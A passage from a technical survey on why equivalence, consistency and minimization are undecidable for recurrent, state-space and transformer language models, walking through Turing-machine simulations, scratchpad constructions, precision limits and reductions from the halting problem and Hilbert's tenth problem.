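| aⁿ with n < T | 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ | 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ |
| aᵀ | 1/2ᵀ⁺¹ | (1/2ᵀ) · e/(e + 1) |
| aⁿ with n > T | 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ | (1/2ⁿ) · 1/(e + 1) |

For T = 3, the string aaa has a probability of 0.0625 in the reference model and about 0.091 in the constructed one. For any T, aᵀ is about 1.46 times as probable in the constructed model as in the reference model, and every longer string is about 0.54 times as probable. The models are therefore equivalent if and only if M never halts.

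The general reduction needed a clock that counts the symbols of the input. Here the model simulates one step of M for each token, so the input string serves as the clock. The models in this proof always halt, and they perform the same number of arithmetic operations for every token, although the numbers grow longer. Equivalence is undecidable for them even though they have no extra computation steps before they produce an output.

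Limiting the number of units does not restore decidability either. A network of 886 saturated-linear units can simulate a universal Turing machine, so a network of 1,772 ReLU units can too. If the initial state can be any list of rational numbers, it can contain the description of M as before, so equivalence is undecidable among models of this size.

### Consistency and minimization

Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether a language model is consistent, meaning that it stops generating text with probability 1. They add three units to the simulation of the Turing machine M. The first switches to 1 after M halts and stays there. The second counts the steps. The third stays at 0 until M has halted and then grows by 3 per step. The score for "a" is the step count, and the score for the end marker is the third unit's value minus the step count.

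If M never halts, the probability of the end marker falls from 0.12 at the first step to 0.018 at the second and 0.002 at the third. The model then probably never stops, so it is inconsistent. If M halts, the end marker's score eventually overtakes the score for "a", and the model stops with probability 1. An algorithm that decides whether such a model is consistent would therefore solve the halting problem.

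Minimization is the problem of deciding whether a given network has an equivalent with at most n hidden units. Chen and colleagues show that this is undecidable even for n = 0. A network with no hidden units gives the same next-token probabilities at every step. The model from the equivalence proof therefore has an equivalent with no hidden units exactly when its end-marker probability stays at 1/2, which means that M never halts. People who compress recurrent networks can still find smaller equivalents in many cases, but no algorithm can always find the smallest.

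In the same paper, Chen and colleagues consider the search for a model's most probable string, which in a translation model corresponds to the best translation. For consistent models, it is NP-complete to decide whether some string of at most polynomial length has a probability above a given threshold. They see this as some justification for the approximate searches that translation systems use.

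### How long the shortest distinguishing input can be

Chen and colleagues use the Busy Beaver function to prove the earlier result that no computable function of a consistent model's size bounds the length of its most probable string. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with n states and two tape symbols that halts when started on an empty tape. No computable function g satisfies g(n) ≥ BB(n) for every n. If one did, an algorithm could decide whether such a machine halts on an empty tape by running it for g(n) steps, since a machine still running after that would never halt.

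For an n-state machine, the description of the model from the consistency proof is at most c(4n + 16) long, where c is a constant. If the machine halts after T steps, the model is consistent, every string of up to T symbols has a probability below 0.12, and some string of about 3T symbols has a probability of at least 0.25. The most probable string therefore has more than T symbols. A computable bound on its length would give a computable bound on BB(n), and no such bound exists.

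Chen and colleagues do not state a matching result for the shortest distinguishing input, but one follows from their equivalence proof. The derivation is short:

- Let D(m) be the length of the longest "shortest distinguishing input" among all inequivalent pairs of models whose combined description has length at most m. There are only finitely many such pairs, so D(m) is a finite number.
- For an n-state machine that halts after T steps, the constructed model and the reference agree on every string shorter than T symbols and disagree on aᵀ. Their shortest distinguishing input therefore has exactly T symbols.
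- The combined description of the two models has length at most kn + d for some constants k and d. Choosing the n-state machine that runs longest before halting gives D(kn + d) ≥ BB(n).

BB eventually exceeds every computable function, so D does too. This strengthens the earlier observation that no computable formula gives a sufficient test length. For any computable formula and all sufficiently large sizes, some two models within that size agree on every string up to the length the formula gives but differ on a longer one. This holds even if one model is always the trivial reference and the alphabet has only one letter.

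### Comparing a recurrent network with a finite automaton

The reference model in this proof is simple enough to be replaced with a probabilistic automaton. Marzouk and de la Higuera's *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* uses an automaton with a single state, which emits "a" or stops, each with probability 1/2. Equivalence between a ReLU language model and a given probabilistic automaton is therefore undecidable, even when the automaton has only one state.

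This undecidability affects a common way of interpreting recurrent networks, which is to extract an automaton that behaves like the network and study that instead. One line of work adapts L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by repeatedly checking whether its current guess is equivalent to the target. No algorithm can always decide this for a general ReLU network, so extraction methods must rely on approximate checks, such as sampling. Marzouk and de la Higuera add that no algorithm can compute an exact distance between the two models' probability distributions, for any choice of distance, because the distance is zero exactly when the models are equivalent.

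They also prove that checking a weaker requirement, agreement on all strings of up to m symbols, is EXP-hard when m is written in binary. EXP-hard means at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. The proof uses the same construction but limits M's running time to m steps.

They also show that, for consistent models and strings of bounded length, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network's and an automaton's probabilities ever differ by more than a given amount. The network in this proof ignores its input and gives the same next-token probabilities at every step, so the difficulty comes entirely from the automaton, which encodes a logical formula. They rightly note that this makes the result easy to extend to other recurrent architectures, but it also means that the result is little evidence of how hard recurrent networks themselves are to analyse.

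Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether equivalence with a finite-state machine is still undecidable when the units use smooth functions such as the sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent. Siegelmann and Sontag had already noted that smooth functions are harder to handle because their values are generally not rational, so a network cannot easily hold an exact 0 or 1.

### A compiler and a universal network

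*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) implements the construction in software. The user supplies a transition table and a set of halting states, and the program returns a network with all its weights set, without training. For the recurrent version, the program lists every combination of machine state and stack tops, specifies the required next state and stack operations for each, and solves the resulting linear equations for the output weights. In one example, the network checks whether parentheses are balanced, using one stack for the unread input and the other for the opening parentheses not yet matched.

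The software also quickly runs into the limits of ordinary computer arithmetic. Bates provides a version with four layers per machine step, which uses base 4, and a version with one layer, which uses base 40. In base 40, each pop multiplies any rounding error by 40. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 bits of precision, so only about nine pops are reliable, which is enough for a string of four matched pairs of parentheses. Base 4 stays accurate for longer because each stack symbol takes exactly two bits, so a 32-bit number, with 24 bits of precision, can hold about 12 symbols exactly. Beyond that, the computer begins to round away the bottom of the stack. The compiled program is therefore not Turing-complete when it runs on a real machine, since a network with fixed precision has only finitely many states.

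Other researchers have studied how small a universal network can be. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* (2025), construct a single ReLU network with at most 12 units per layer that can approximate any continuous function from the cube [0,1]ᵈ to itself, where the dimension d is fixed in advance. The initial state contains the input x, a description of the function and the desired accuracy, and the network is then applied repeatedly to its own output. For functions made of finitely many linear pieces, the number of repetitions is polynomially related to the time a Turing machine would need.

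The main difficulty is that x is an ordinary real number, not one written with only the digits 1 and 3, and no continuous function can convert every x correctly. Bournez and colleagues run two converters in parallel on slightly shifted copies of x. At least one is always correct, and an error signal indicates which result to use. They also prove that three units per layer are enough to simulate one step of any Turing machine if its tape is already in the right code.

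*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) adds a fourth unit to handle starting points that are not valid codes. This unit changes from 0 to a positive value as soon as the simulation reads a digit other than 1 or 3, and it never returns to 0. This matters because verification tools usually check a whole region of starting points, while the valid codes are scattered points with gaps between them. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide whether a network of this kind, started somewhere in one box-shaped region, ever enters another. If the number of repetitions is limited, the problem is NP-complete when the limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete when written in binary.

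Their simulation also implies that equivalence with a network that always outputs zero is undecidable, even with four units per layer in the repeated part. Because gaps separate the codes for different states, one can add an output that is positive when the simulated machine is in its halting state and zero in every other state. From a fixed valid starting point, the network then outputs only zeros exactly when the machine never halts.

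### Constructed and trained networks

A natural and strong objection is that nobody trains a network to keep a Turing machine's tape in the digits of one unit. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* notes that hardware limits would soon stop a network from storing large objects this way. Bates's single-layer network, for example, managed only nine reliable pops. The construction is also sensitive to noise. Siegelmann observed that small enough errors do not affect the computation over any given finite time, but how small they have to be depends on that time. Each pop multiplies errors by 4, so after nine pops in a row an error of one millionth grows to more than 1/4, the whole width of the gap between a 0 and a 1 on top of the stack.

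However, the theorem concerns algorithms that must work for every pair of networks, including hand-built ones. A compiler such as Bates's makes such networks easy to build, and they can be hard to recognise. Bates notes that a trained network computing the same function could have its units permuted, rescaled and mixed together, and someone could disguise a compiled network in similar ways. A network whose weights do not resemble the textbook construction may therefore still implement it, so the lack of resemblance is weak evidence that the network does something simpler.

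Restricting attention to "trained networks" also does not by itself define a class one can prove anything about. Chen and colleagues give a two-layer language model whose training data consist of the single string "a". All the gradients are zero, so training does not change the weights, yet the model is inconsistent, meaning that with positive probability it never stops generating text. They chose the starting weights by hand, so the example is not evidence about typical training runs, but it does show that a model can reach a point where gradient descent stops and still behave badly on strings outside the training data.

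A more useful response to the theorem would be to name a property that an algorithm can check and that rules out the constructions. Bournez and colleagues suggest requiring that the network's repeated step never increase the distance between two states. Their simulation depends on stretching small differences by a factor of 4, which such a network cannot do. They believe that questions about these networks become easier when the number of steps is limited, but they leave this open.

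The argument is simple under a slightly stronger condition. Suppose that in two ReLU language models each recurrent step multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most a fixed λ < 1. This holds if the recurrent weight matrix A has a norm of at most λ, which one can check from the weights. The influence of everything before the last k tokens is then at most a constant times λᵏ. An algorithm can compare the models' next-token probabilities on all strings of up to k tokens. For any chosen δ > 0, if k is large enough, the largest difference it finds is within δ of the largest difference on strings of every length.

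The maximum difference between two such models can therefore be computed to any accuracy, which is impossible for recurrent networks in general. However, the method requires a lot of computation. With λ = 0.9, it takes about 131 tokens to reduce the influence of earlier text by a factor of a million, and the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. The method also cannot decide whether two models are exactly equal, because their difference may be smaller than the chosen δ. Ordinary training does not ensure that a network satisfies the condition.

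## Transformers with an unbounded scratchpad

A transformer can keep track of a Turing machine's tape by writing down each change the machine makes to it and working out from these notes what any square now contains. This works even though the transformer has no hidden state in which to keep the tape and cannot change a token after writing it.

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló) gave the first simulation of this kind, for a transformer with separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) adapted it to the single-part "decoder-only" design that current language models use.

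### One token per machine step

For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that contains the new state, the symbol written and the head's move (+1 for right, −1 for left). A machine has finitely many states and symbols, so there are finitely many such triples, and each can have its own entry in the vocabulary. The transformer produces the next token as follows:

1. An attention head adds up the moves in all the earlier tokens. The sum shows how far the machine's head now is from its starting square.
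2. Another attention head finds the most recent step at which the machine was on this square, and copies the symbol it wrote then. If there was no such step, the square still has its original content, which is an input symbol or a blank.
3. The latest token contains the current state. A feedforward layer that stores the transition table turns this state and the symbol from step 2 into the next triple.

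Consider a machine that swaps the first two letters of its input. It stores the first letter in its state and replaces it on the tape with a marker X. It then stores the second letter, writes the first letter over it, and goes back to write the second letter over the X. On the input ab, the run takes three steps.

| Step | Sum of earlier moves | Square | Symbol found there | Current state | Token written |
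|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | a (input) | start | (hold a, X, +1) |
| 2 | +1 | 2 | b (input) | hold a | (hold b, a, −1) |
| 3 | +1 − 1 = 0 | 1 | X (written at step 1) | hold b | (halt, b, +1) |

At step 3 the input still shows an a on square 1, but the lookup returns X because the machine has overwritten the a. After the halting token, the transformer uses the same lookup to write its answer. The latest symbols on squares 1 and 2 are b and a, so it writes ba. A run of t steps takes t tokens, plus one for each symbol of the answer.

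### How attention finds the right square

Attention computes averages rather than sums, so at position i, an attention head that weights all earlier tokens equally outputs h/i, where h is the number of the tape square. Square 3 therefore appears as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/25 at position 25, and the model has to treat both values as the same square. The model can also compute 1/i by averaging a value that is 1 at the start marker and 0 everywhere else.

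Merrill and Sabharwal use layer normalization, a standard component that rescales a vector to a fixed length. The model forms the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and normalizes it. The factor 1/i cancels, which leaves

φ(h) = (h, 1, −h, −1) / √(2h² + 2).

For two squares h and k, the dot product is

φ(h)·φ(k) = (hk + 1) / √((h² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 if h = k and is smaller otherwise. Hard attention to the highest score therefore selects the steps at which the machine was on the right square. An extra term in the score, which increases with position, makes the latest of them win.

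The scores of neighbouring squares are very close. For squares 100 and 101, the dot product is about 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁹, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit floating point. Longer computations therefore need more precision, although the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of n + t, where n is the input length.

### Assumptions of the two constructions

Both constructions use hard attention in which tokens that tie for the highest score share the weight equally. Pérez and colleagues also assume exact rational arithmetic. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) lists two further departures from ordinary transformers: position encodings that contain i, 1/i and 1/i², and an attention score equal to minus the absolute value of the dot product, so that the highest-scoring token is the one whose dot product with the query is closest to zero. It adds that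 a number of bits of precision proportional to log T is enough for a run of T steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs no position encodings if the text begins with a start marker. It requires that each position attend only to earlier positions, not to itself, and that each layer can normalize a chosen part of its input instead of all of it. Their theorem covers machines whose running time is at most polynomial in the input length.

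This time limit does not prevent undecidability, because the machine in the clock construction runs in polynomial time. The simulation is also effective, so no algorithm can decide, for every pair of these transformers, whether they give the same final answer on every input. Pérez and colleagues had left to future work the question of how far undecidability extends to language-modelling problems for transformers.

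Merrill and Sabharwal also determined how the length of the scratchpad limits what such a model can compute. With a polynomial number of scratchpad tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P. With a number proportional to the input length, it can recognise every language that a finite automaton can, but no language that needs memory growing faster than the input length. The memory limit holds because a Turing machine can simulate the transformer by storing only the tokens and recomputing everything else in logarithmic memory. If the number of tokens grows only logarithmically, the model can solve only problems that need no more than logarithmic memory, so a scratchpad this short adds little to what a transformer can do in a single pass.

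### Softmax attention

Trained transformers use softmax instead of hard attention, and on a long text many small weights can together outweigh the one that matters. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) simulate a counter machine, which avoids having to find the latest symbol on a square. A counter machine has a finite set of states and a few counters, which it can increase, decrease and compare with zero. Such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can.

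The transformer writes one token each time the counter machine makes a transition. A counter's current value is its initial value plus, for each transition, the change that transition makes times the number of its tokens, so the order of the tokens does not matter. Softmax attention can count tokens by giving them all equal weight.

For example, to check whether a string has an even number of a's, the model repeatedly writes a token that stands for "subtract 2". It continues while the number of a's minus twice the number of these tokens is positive. With four a's, this difference goes from 4 to 2 to 0 and the model accepts. With three, it goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies and the model rejects.

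The proof still changes the standard transformer by multiplying attention scores by log n, where n is the current length of the text, and by allowing feedforward units that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold.

Without position encodings, the construction works for languages that use a single letter, ignore the order of letters, or arrange letters in fixed blocks, as in aaabbcc. Jiang and colleagues prove that it does not extend to all languages, and palindromes are a counterexample. On inputs of up to n letters, any such counting program accepts the same strings as some finite automaton whose number of states is polynomial in n. An automaton that recognises palindromes over a two-letter alphabet needs at least 2ⁿᐟ² states, because it must store the whole first half of the string.

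Relative position encodings remove this limit. They add a term to the attention score that depends on the two tokens' positions, and one fixed encoding works for every Turing machine. The model adds filler tokens until the length of the text, written in binary, encodes which positions of the input hold a given letter. It does this for each letter in turn, and the simulated machine then starts with the resulting numbers in its counters. The method is extremely slow because at least one of these numbers needs a digit for every letter of the input. An input of 20 letters requires a text of more than two million tokens before the simulation begins.

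The single-letter case is enough for undecidability because the clock construction needs only the length of the input. It is therefore impossible in general to decide whether two softmax transformers accept the same strings, even without position encodings.

### Low precision

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) reduce the required precision much further by letting the network's size depend on the running time. For any time limit T, they construct a softmax transformer that simulates a given machine on every run of up to T steps. Its depth and width are proportional to log T, and its number of bits per value is proportional to log log T.

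The larger network can store a position in binary, with one digit in each coordinate, and in the underlying hard-attention design every hidden value is −1, 0 or 1. The right token's attention score is then clearly higher than the others, so softmax can select it without very large weights. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that the 16-bit format bfloat16 is accurate enough for up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They also wrote a program that compiles Turing machines into transformers, and tested it on randomly generated machines.

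The following table, based on their comparison, shows how the requirements grow for a run of t steps under a time limit T, ignoring constant factors.

| Construction | Attention | Depth and width | Bits of precision | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard | fixed | log T | t |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | fixed | T | exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | log T | log log T | t |

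The reduction from the halting problem needs one fixed network that is correct on inputs of every length, because M may halt after any number of steps. A network whose size grows with the time limit T is guaranteed to simulate M correctly only up to T steps. The low-precision result shows that ordinary number formats can support very long computations, but it does not by itself prove that equivalence is undecidable.

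### One model, many prompts

The constructions so far build a separate transformer for each Turing machine. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that a single transformer with fixed weights can compute any computable function if the text begins with the right prompt.

The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions move a head, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or halt. A fixed vocabulary is enough to write any program in this form, even though Turing machines can have any number of states. The transformer executes the program and records each step in its scratchpad. A computation that takes a Turing machine t steps needs at most about t log t tokens.

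Two simple procedures outside the transformer convert the input into tokens and extract the answer from the generated text. They run in time proportional to the length of the input and of the answer, so they cannot do the computation themselves. The proof assumes hard attention and exact arithmetic. As Qiu and colleagues note, applying the earlier construction of Pérez and colleagues to a universal Turing machine would also produce such a transformer, but their own construction is simpler to build and analyse.

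Two prompts are equivalent if the model gives the same final answer after either of them, whatever input follows. A short derivation from Qiu and colleagues' theorem shows that prompt equivalence is undecidable, though they do not discuss this problem. The program from the clock construction can be set to answer 1 if M has halted in time and 0 if not. An algorithm can translate this program into a prompt p by following their proof. Let p₀ be a prompt for a program that always answers 0.

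The prompts p and p₀ are equivalent if and only if M never halts on x, so an algorithm for prompt equivalence would solve the halting problem. The model always produces an answer after either prompt, and its weights are the same in every instance. Therefore, even someone who completely understood the weights would have no general method for telling whether two prompts have the same effect.

It also follows that no algorithm can find, for every prompt, a shortest equivalent one. Only finitely many prompts are shortest among those equivalent to p₀, so a program could store them in a list. If such an algorithm existed, a prompt would be equivalent to p₀ exactly when the algorithm's output for it was on the list, so we could decide a problem that we have just shown to be undecidable.

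These conclusions apply only to final answers. The scratchpads written after p and p₀ differ, so comparing the complete texts would immediately distinguish the two prompts. The conclusions also apply to a transformer designed to follow every program exactly, and nobody has shown that any trained language model does this.

### An objection based on long inputs

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single fixed transformer is not Turing-complete, even with a scratchpad. They describe most earlier results as constructing a different transformer for each input length. That description fits Brösamle and Eckstein's theorem, but not the constructions by Pérez and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal, or Jiang and colleagues, which use the same weights for every input length. The negative results do not contradict these constructions,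 because the two sets of results rest on different assumptions.

One of their theorems applies when every number is rounded to a fixed number of decimal places. Position encodings then eventually repeat, and small attention weights become zero. When an input repeats the same block often enough, the model can no longer tell k repetitions from k + C, for some constant C, so it cannot evaluate 1 + 1 + … + 1 for sums of every length. The positive results are consistent with this because each lets either the precision or the size of the network grow. Pérez and colleagues had already pointed out that their own model is not Turing-complete with fixed precision.

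The more interesting argument applies even with exact arithmetic. In the softmax transformers that Qiao and colleagues consider, attention scores stay within fixed bounds, so on a text of n tokens no token can receive more than a constant times 1/n of the weight. They prove that changing any one token except the last changes the output scores by at most

C · (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n,

where L is the number of layers and C depends only on the model. This bound tends to zero as n grows. On long inputs, such a model therefore cannot keep the correct next token ahead of the others by a fixed margin if changing a single symbol changes the answer, as it does in arithmetic.

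Several assumptions separate this result from the positive ones:

- Hard attention can give all the weight to one token, however long the text is. Multiplying softmax scores by log n has a similar effect. Suppose that a text has a million tokens and the right one scores 10 higher than each of the others. Ordinary softmax gives it about 2% of the weight. If the model first multiplies the scores by ln n, a lead of only 2 is enough to give it 99.9999%.
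- The proof requires that no component of the network magnifies small differences by more than a fixed factor. Merrill and Sabharwal's layer normalization can magnify them without limit, because it rescales even a tiny vector to length 1. The threshold units that Jiang and colleagues allow can also turn a tiny difference into a jump from 0 to 1.
- The positive results choose the token with the highest score, however small its lead. Qiao and colleagues require a fixed lead, and they leave open whether a transformer with exact arithmetic is Turing-complete without any such condition.

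Their objection identifies a real gap, because none of these constructions gives a softmax transformer with fixed weights, unscaled attention scores and only standard components. The constructions therefore do not prove that equivalence is undecidable for that class.

However, the sensitivity bound is unlikely to explain why current models make mistakes on long inputs. For a model with 32 layers, (ln n)³¹/n falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 10⁶⁸ tokens, so at any practical length the bound allows a single token to have a large effect.

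Qiao and colleagues also show that an agent can be Turing-complete even if its transformers have fixed precision. The agent calls them repeatedly on small parts of an external memory and writes the results back. In a test on 1,300 arithmetic expressions, GLM4.5-air got 73% right in a single response and 83% as part of such an agent. On expressions with 30 operations, the agent's lead was 35 percentage points. These results suggest that breaking up long calculations helps in practice, but the expressions were much too short to test the theorem about sensitivity.

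### What training finds

The positive theorems all establish that suitable weights exist, and their proofs show how to calculate them. As with recurrent networks, this is enough for undecidability, but it does not mean that training would find these weights. Merrill and Sabharwal say so explicitly, as do Brösamle and Eckstein, who also point out that transformers are hard to train even on tasks that a finite automaton can do.

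Qiao and colleagues go further and prove that, under certain conditions, training has zero probability of finding weights that compute arithmetic correctly on every input. They assume that the trained weights follow a continuous probability distribution and that only a limited number of scratchpads count as correct for each input.

This result does not affect whether equivalence is decidable. The undecidability proofs use networks with rational weights, and the set of all such networks also has probability zero under a continuous distribution. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not apply to weights stored with finite precision. Such weights have only finitely many possible settings, and any one of them can have a positive probability.

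The evidence from actual training is mixed. Jiang and colleagues prove that an idealized learner that favours simple transformers and sees all inputs up to some sufficient length learns a model that is correct on inputs of every length. The theorem does not give this sufficient length.

They also trained small transformers on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising prime numbers, with inputs of up to 100 tokens. On inputs of 201 to 300 tokens, the models were at least 99.7% accurate with numbers in unary, and 100% accurate with numbers in binary and relative position encodings. Without these encodings, accuracy on binary numbers was between 64% and 95% at the training lengths and zero at 201 to 300 tokens. These results match the limit in their theory, although 300 tokens is a short text.

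Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a standard search procedure. Models that periodically replaced their scratchpad with a short summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept everything failed once the scratchpad exceeded a certain length. Making these models larger helped, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. In this task, the models were limited by their size, as the low-precision construction would suggest, and not by the precision that earlier constructions require.

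## Models that always halt can still have undecidable equivalence

Two models are equivalent here if they accept the same strings. Turing-completeness makes equivalence undecidable, but equivalence can also be undecidable without it. A model that reads its input once and then stops may be far too weak to run a Turing machine, but it can still check a written record of a Turing machine's run if the input contains one. This is enough to make equivalence undecidable.

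### From checking records to equivalence

A run that halts has finitely many steps, so one can write it as a finite string. Suppose an algorithm can turn any machine M into a model V that accepts a string exactly when the string is a correct record of M's run from its start to its halting state. If M halts, V accepts this record; otherwise, no such record exists and V rejects every string. An algorithm for the emptiness problem would therefore solve the halting problem.

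Equivalence is then undecidable too, because V accepts nothing exactly when it is equivalent to a model that rejects everything. Many classes also allow the opposite translation. A combined model runs two models side by side and accepts a string if only one of them does, so it accepts nothing exactly when the two are equivalent.

Rice's theorem does not give this result, because it requires a translation from every Turing machine into a model that computes the same function. V only checks whether its input is M's run, rather than computing what M computes. Because V always halts, the problem is still in Π⁰₁.

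### A state-space model that checks a counter machine

Alsmann and Lange apply this idea to state-space models, using a Minsky machine, a simple machine with two counters that start at 0. In each state, the machine either adds 1 to a counter or tests one. If the tested counter is positive, the machine subtracts 1 from it. If the counter is 0, the machine leaves it unchanged and may go to a different state than it would after subtracting. No algorithm can decide, for any given Minsky machine, whether it eventually reaches its final state.

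The following small machine starts in state A and halts in state H.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | add 1 to counter 1 (inc₁) | B |
| B | if counter 1 is positive, subtract 1 (dec₁) | C |
| B | if counter 1 is 0, leave it (zero₁) | H |
| C | add 1 to counter 2 (inc₂) | B |

The machine puts 1 into counter 1, moves it to counter 2 and halts after four steps. In the construction, each letter of the alphabet combines an action with the state it leads to. This machine therefore has an alphabet of four letters, and the record of its run is the string

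(inc₁, B) (dec₁, C) (inc₂, B) (zero₁, H).

The record leaves out the counter values and the state before each step. The model works these out in three layers:

1. The first layer keeps a running sum for each counter. The action inc adds 1, dec adds −1 and a zero test adds 0.
2. The second layer recovers the previous state. A feed-forward network then checks that the machine's table allows the step, that no counter has become negative after a subtraction, and that a counter that passes a zero test really is 0. It outputs a positive number if any of these checks fails and 0 otherwise.
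3. The third layer adds up these error values. The model accepts if the total is 0 and the last letter contains the final state.

For the correct record, the model finds the following values.

| Letter | Counter 1 | Counter 2 | Previous state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (inc₁, B) | 1 | 0 | A | 0 |
| (dec₁, C) | 0 | 0 | B | 0 |
| (inc₂, B) | 0 | 1 | C | 0 |
| (zero₁, H) | 0 | 1 | B | 0 |

The string (inc₁, B) (zero₁, H) also ends in the final state, and the table allows both of its steps. However, counter 1 is 1 at the zero test, so the model rejects the string. If state C added 1 to counter 1 instead of counter 2, the machine would alternate between B and C forever, and the model built from it would accept no string.

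To recover the previous state, the second layer uses one number per state and the update

hₜ = hₜ₋₁/4 + xₜ,

where xₜ is 1 if the current letter contains that state and 0 otherwise. For state B, the four letters give h = 1, 0.25, 1.0625 and 0.265625. If the current letter does not contain B, then h lies between 1/4 and 1/3 when the previous letter did, and between 0 and 1/12 when it did not. The value 0.265625 therefore shows that the machine was in state B before the last step. Gaps between the possible ranges let a ReLU network read the answer exactly, as they did for a stack stored in base 4. The layer's initial value supplies the starting state A.

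A machine with |Q| states needs a model with three layers and 2|Q| + 9 dimensions, or 17 for the example. The matrices that update the state are diagonal and do not depend on the input, so emptiness is undecidable even for diagonal, time-invariant state-space models.

Alsmann and Lange also show that log precision is enough. After n steps, no counter can exceed n, so each counter fits in about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a run of a million steps. The second layer can discard all but the latest states, and six bits are enough for it.

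The error total is a whole number for every input, so the model can be made to output 1 for a correct record and 0 for every other string. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether two such models' outputs always agree within a tolerance of, say, 0.5.

### A transformer encoder that checks a tiling

A transformer encoder reads its whole input in one pass and writes no scratchpad. Each position may attend to both earlier and later positions, and the final vector at the last position determines whether the model accepts. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* that emptiness is undecidable for a class of such encoders. Their models check a tiling, which is another way to record a computation.

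A tiling problem specifies a finite set of tile types and which types may be adjacent horizontally and vertically. In the version used here, the question is whether tiles can fill a triangle of some size, with one tile in row 0, two in row 1 and so on, starting with a given first tile and ending with a given last tile. Each row can represent the tape of a Turing machine at one moment. A machine that starts at the left end of its tape can reach at most one new square per step, so each row needs only one more tile than the row before. If each tile records three neighbouring squares, the horizontal rules can ensure that adjacent tiles agree on the squares they share, and the vertical rules can ensure that each row follows from the one before. A suitable triangle then exists exactly when the machine halts.

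The input to the transformer lists the tiles row by row. Numbering the positions from 0 gives this arrangement:

| Row | Positions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 6, 7, 8, 9 |

The tile at position 4 is in row 2, column 1. Its right neighbour is at position 5, and the next tile in its column is at position 7. In general, if position i is in row r, the next tile in its column is at position i + r + 1. The transformer must therefore compute the row of each tile before it can check the vertical rules.

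To make this possible, the position encoding contains i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i, which is the position where row i begins. The first layer attends equally to every j for which row j begins at or before the current position. For position 4, these are 0, 1 and 2, because rows 0, 1 and 2 begin at positions 0, 1 and 3. A marker is 1 at the first token and 0 elsewhere, so its average over these three values of j is 1/3. The second layer uses this fraction to find the row number, 2, and then the column.

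The third layer has three attention heads, which look up the previous tile, the next tile, and the next tile in the same column. A head finds its target position f by giving each position j the score −|f − j|, which is highest at j = f. Feed-forward networks then check the rules, and a fourth layer averages the errors over the whole input.

Like the first scratchpad simulations, the construction needs hard attention with shared ties. It also needs a small ReLU network to compute attention scores from the dot product, which standard transformers do not have. The largest numbers grow roughly as n², and the fractions that identify neighbouring rows differ by at least about 1/(2n). Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough to represent these values, so emptiness and equivalence remain undecidable with log precision. They leave open whether softmax attention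 would also be enough.

### Transformers that see only letter counts

In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved that emptiness is undecidable even for much simpler encoders, with two attention layers and no position encodings. Each position attends to the whole input, and the result holds for both softmax and average-hard attention, which splits attention equally among the positions tied for the highest score. Rearranging the letters before the end marker never changes whether such a model accepts, so the model cannot check a run step by step. The proof therefore uses the solution of an equation instead of the record of a run.

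Hilbert's tenth problem is to find an algorithm that decides whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no such algorithm exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Their proof gives a method for translating any question about whether a Turing machine halts into a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the machine halts. An input string can represent a candidate solution by its letter counts, with one letter for each unknown. For example, a string with two x's, three y's and six z's represents x = 2, y = 3 and z = 6.

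The transformer then has to multiply these counts, which it can do by averaging twice. Suppose it has to check whether xy = z. With the end marker, the example string has 12 tokens.

1. In the first layer, every position attends equally to all 12 tokens. The averages are the letter frequencies, 2/12 for x, 3/12 for y and 6/12 for z.
2. A ReLU network creates a new entry in each position's vector. The entry is the frequency of y, 3/12, at positions that hold an x, and 0 everywhere else. The formula is ReLU(u − (1 − v)), where u is the frequency and v is 1 at an x and 0 elsewhere.
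3. The second layer averages this entry over all tokens. Two of the 12 entries are 3/12, so the result is 6/144. For a string of n tokens, it is xy/n².

The model calculates z/n² in the same way, using the end marker instead of x. The marker occurs exactly once, so the result in the example is also 6/144. The two results are equal exactly when xy = z. If an equation contains higher powers, introducing a new unknown for each multiplication turns it into a system of equations that each multiply at most two unknowns. The model can check all of them in parallel, so two layers are always enough.

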